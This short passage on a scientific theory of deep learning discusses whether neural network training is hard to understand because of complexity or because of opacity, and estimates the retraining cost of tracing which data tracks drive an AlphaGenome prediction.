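*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a paper from research that Imbue's *learning mechanics* page says the company supported, is also optimistic about a theory of training. A related essay, *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, argues that researchers already know the basic laws of training and can measure every weight, so the main problem is complexity rather than opacity. Stein and Raidl agree that researchers have full access, but they regard complexity as a cause of opacity, so the disagreement is partly about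 words. They also suggest that the right simplified description of training might make it easier to understand.

A general theory still might not explain a particular prediction. For example, someone might want to know which laboratory measurements led AlphaGenome to respond to the insertion near *TAL1*. The most direct test is to remove one human track, retrain the teachers and the final network, and see whether the prediction changes. Doing this for every track would take 5,930 rounds of training, each repeated several times to separate the effect of the missing data from that of the random start. Removing tracks in pairs to detect redundant ones would take 17.6 million rounds.
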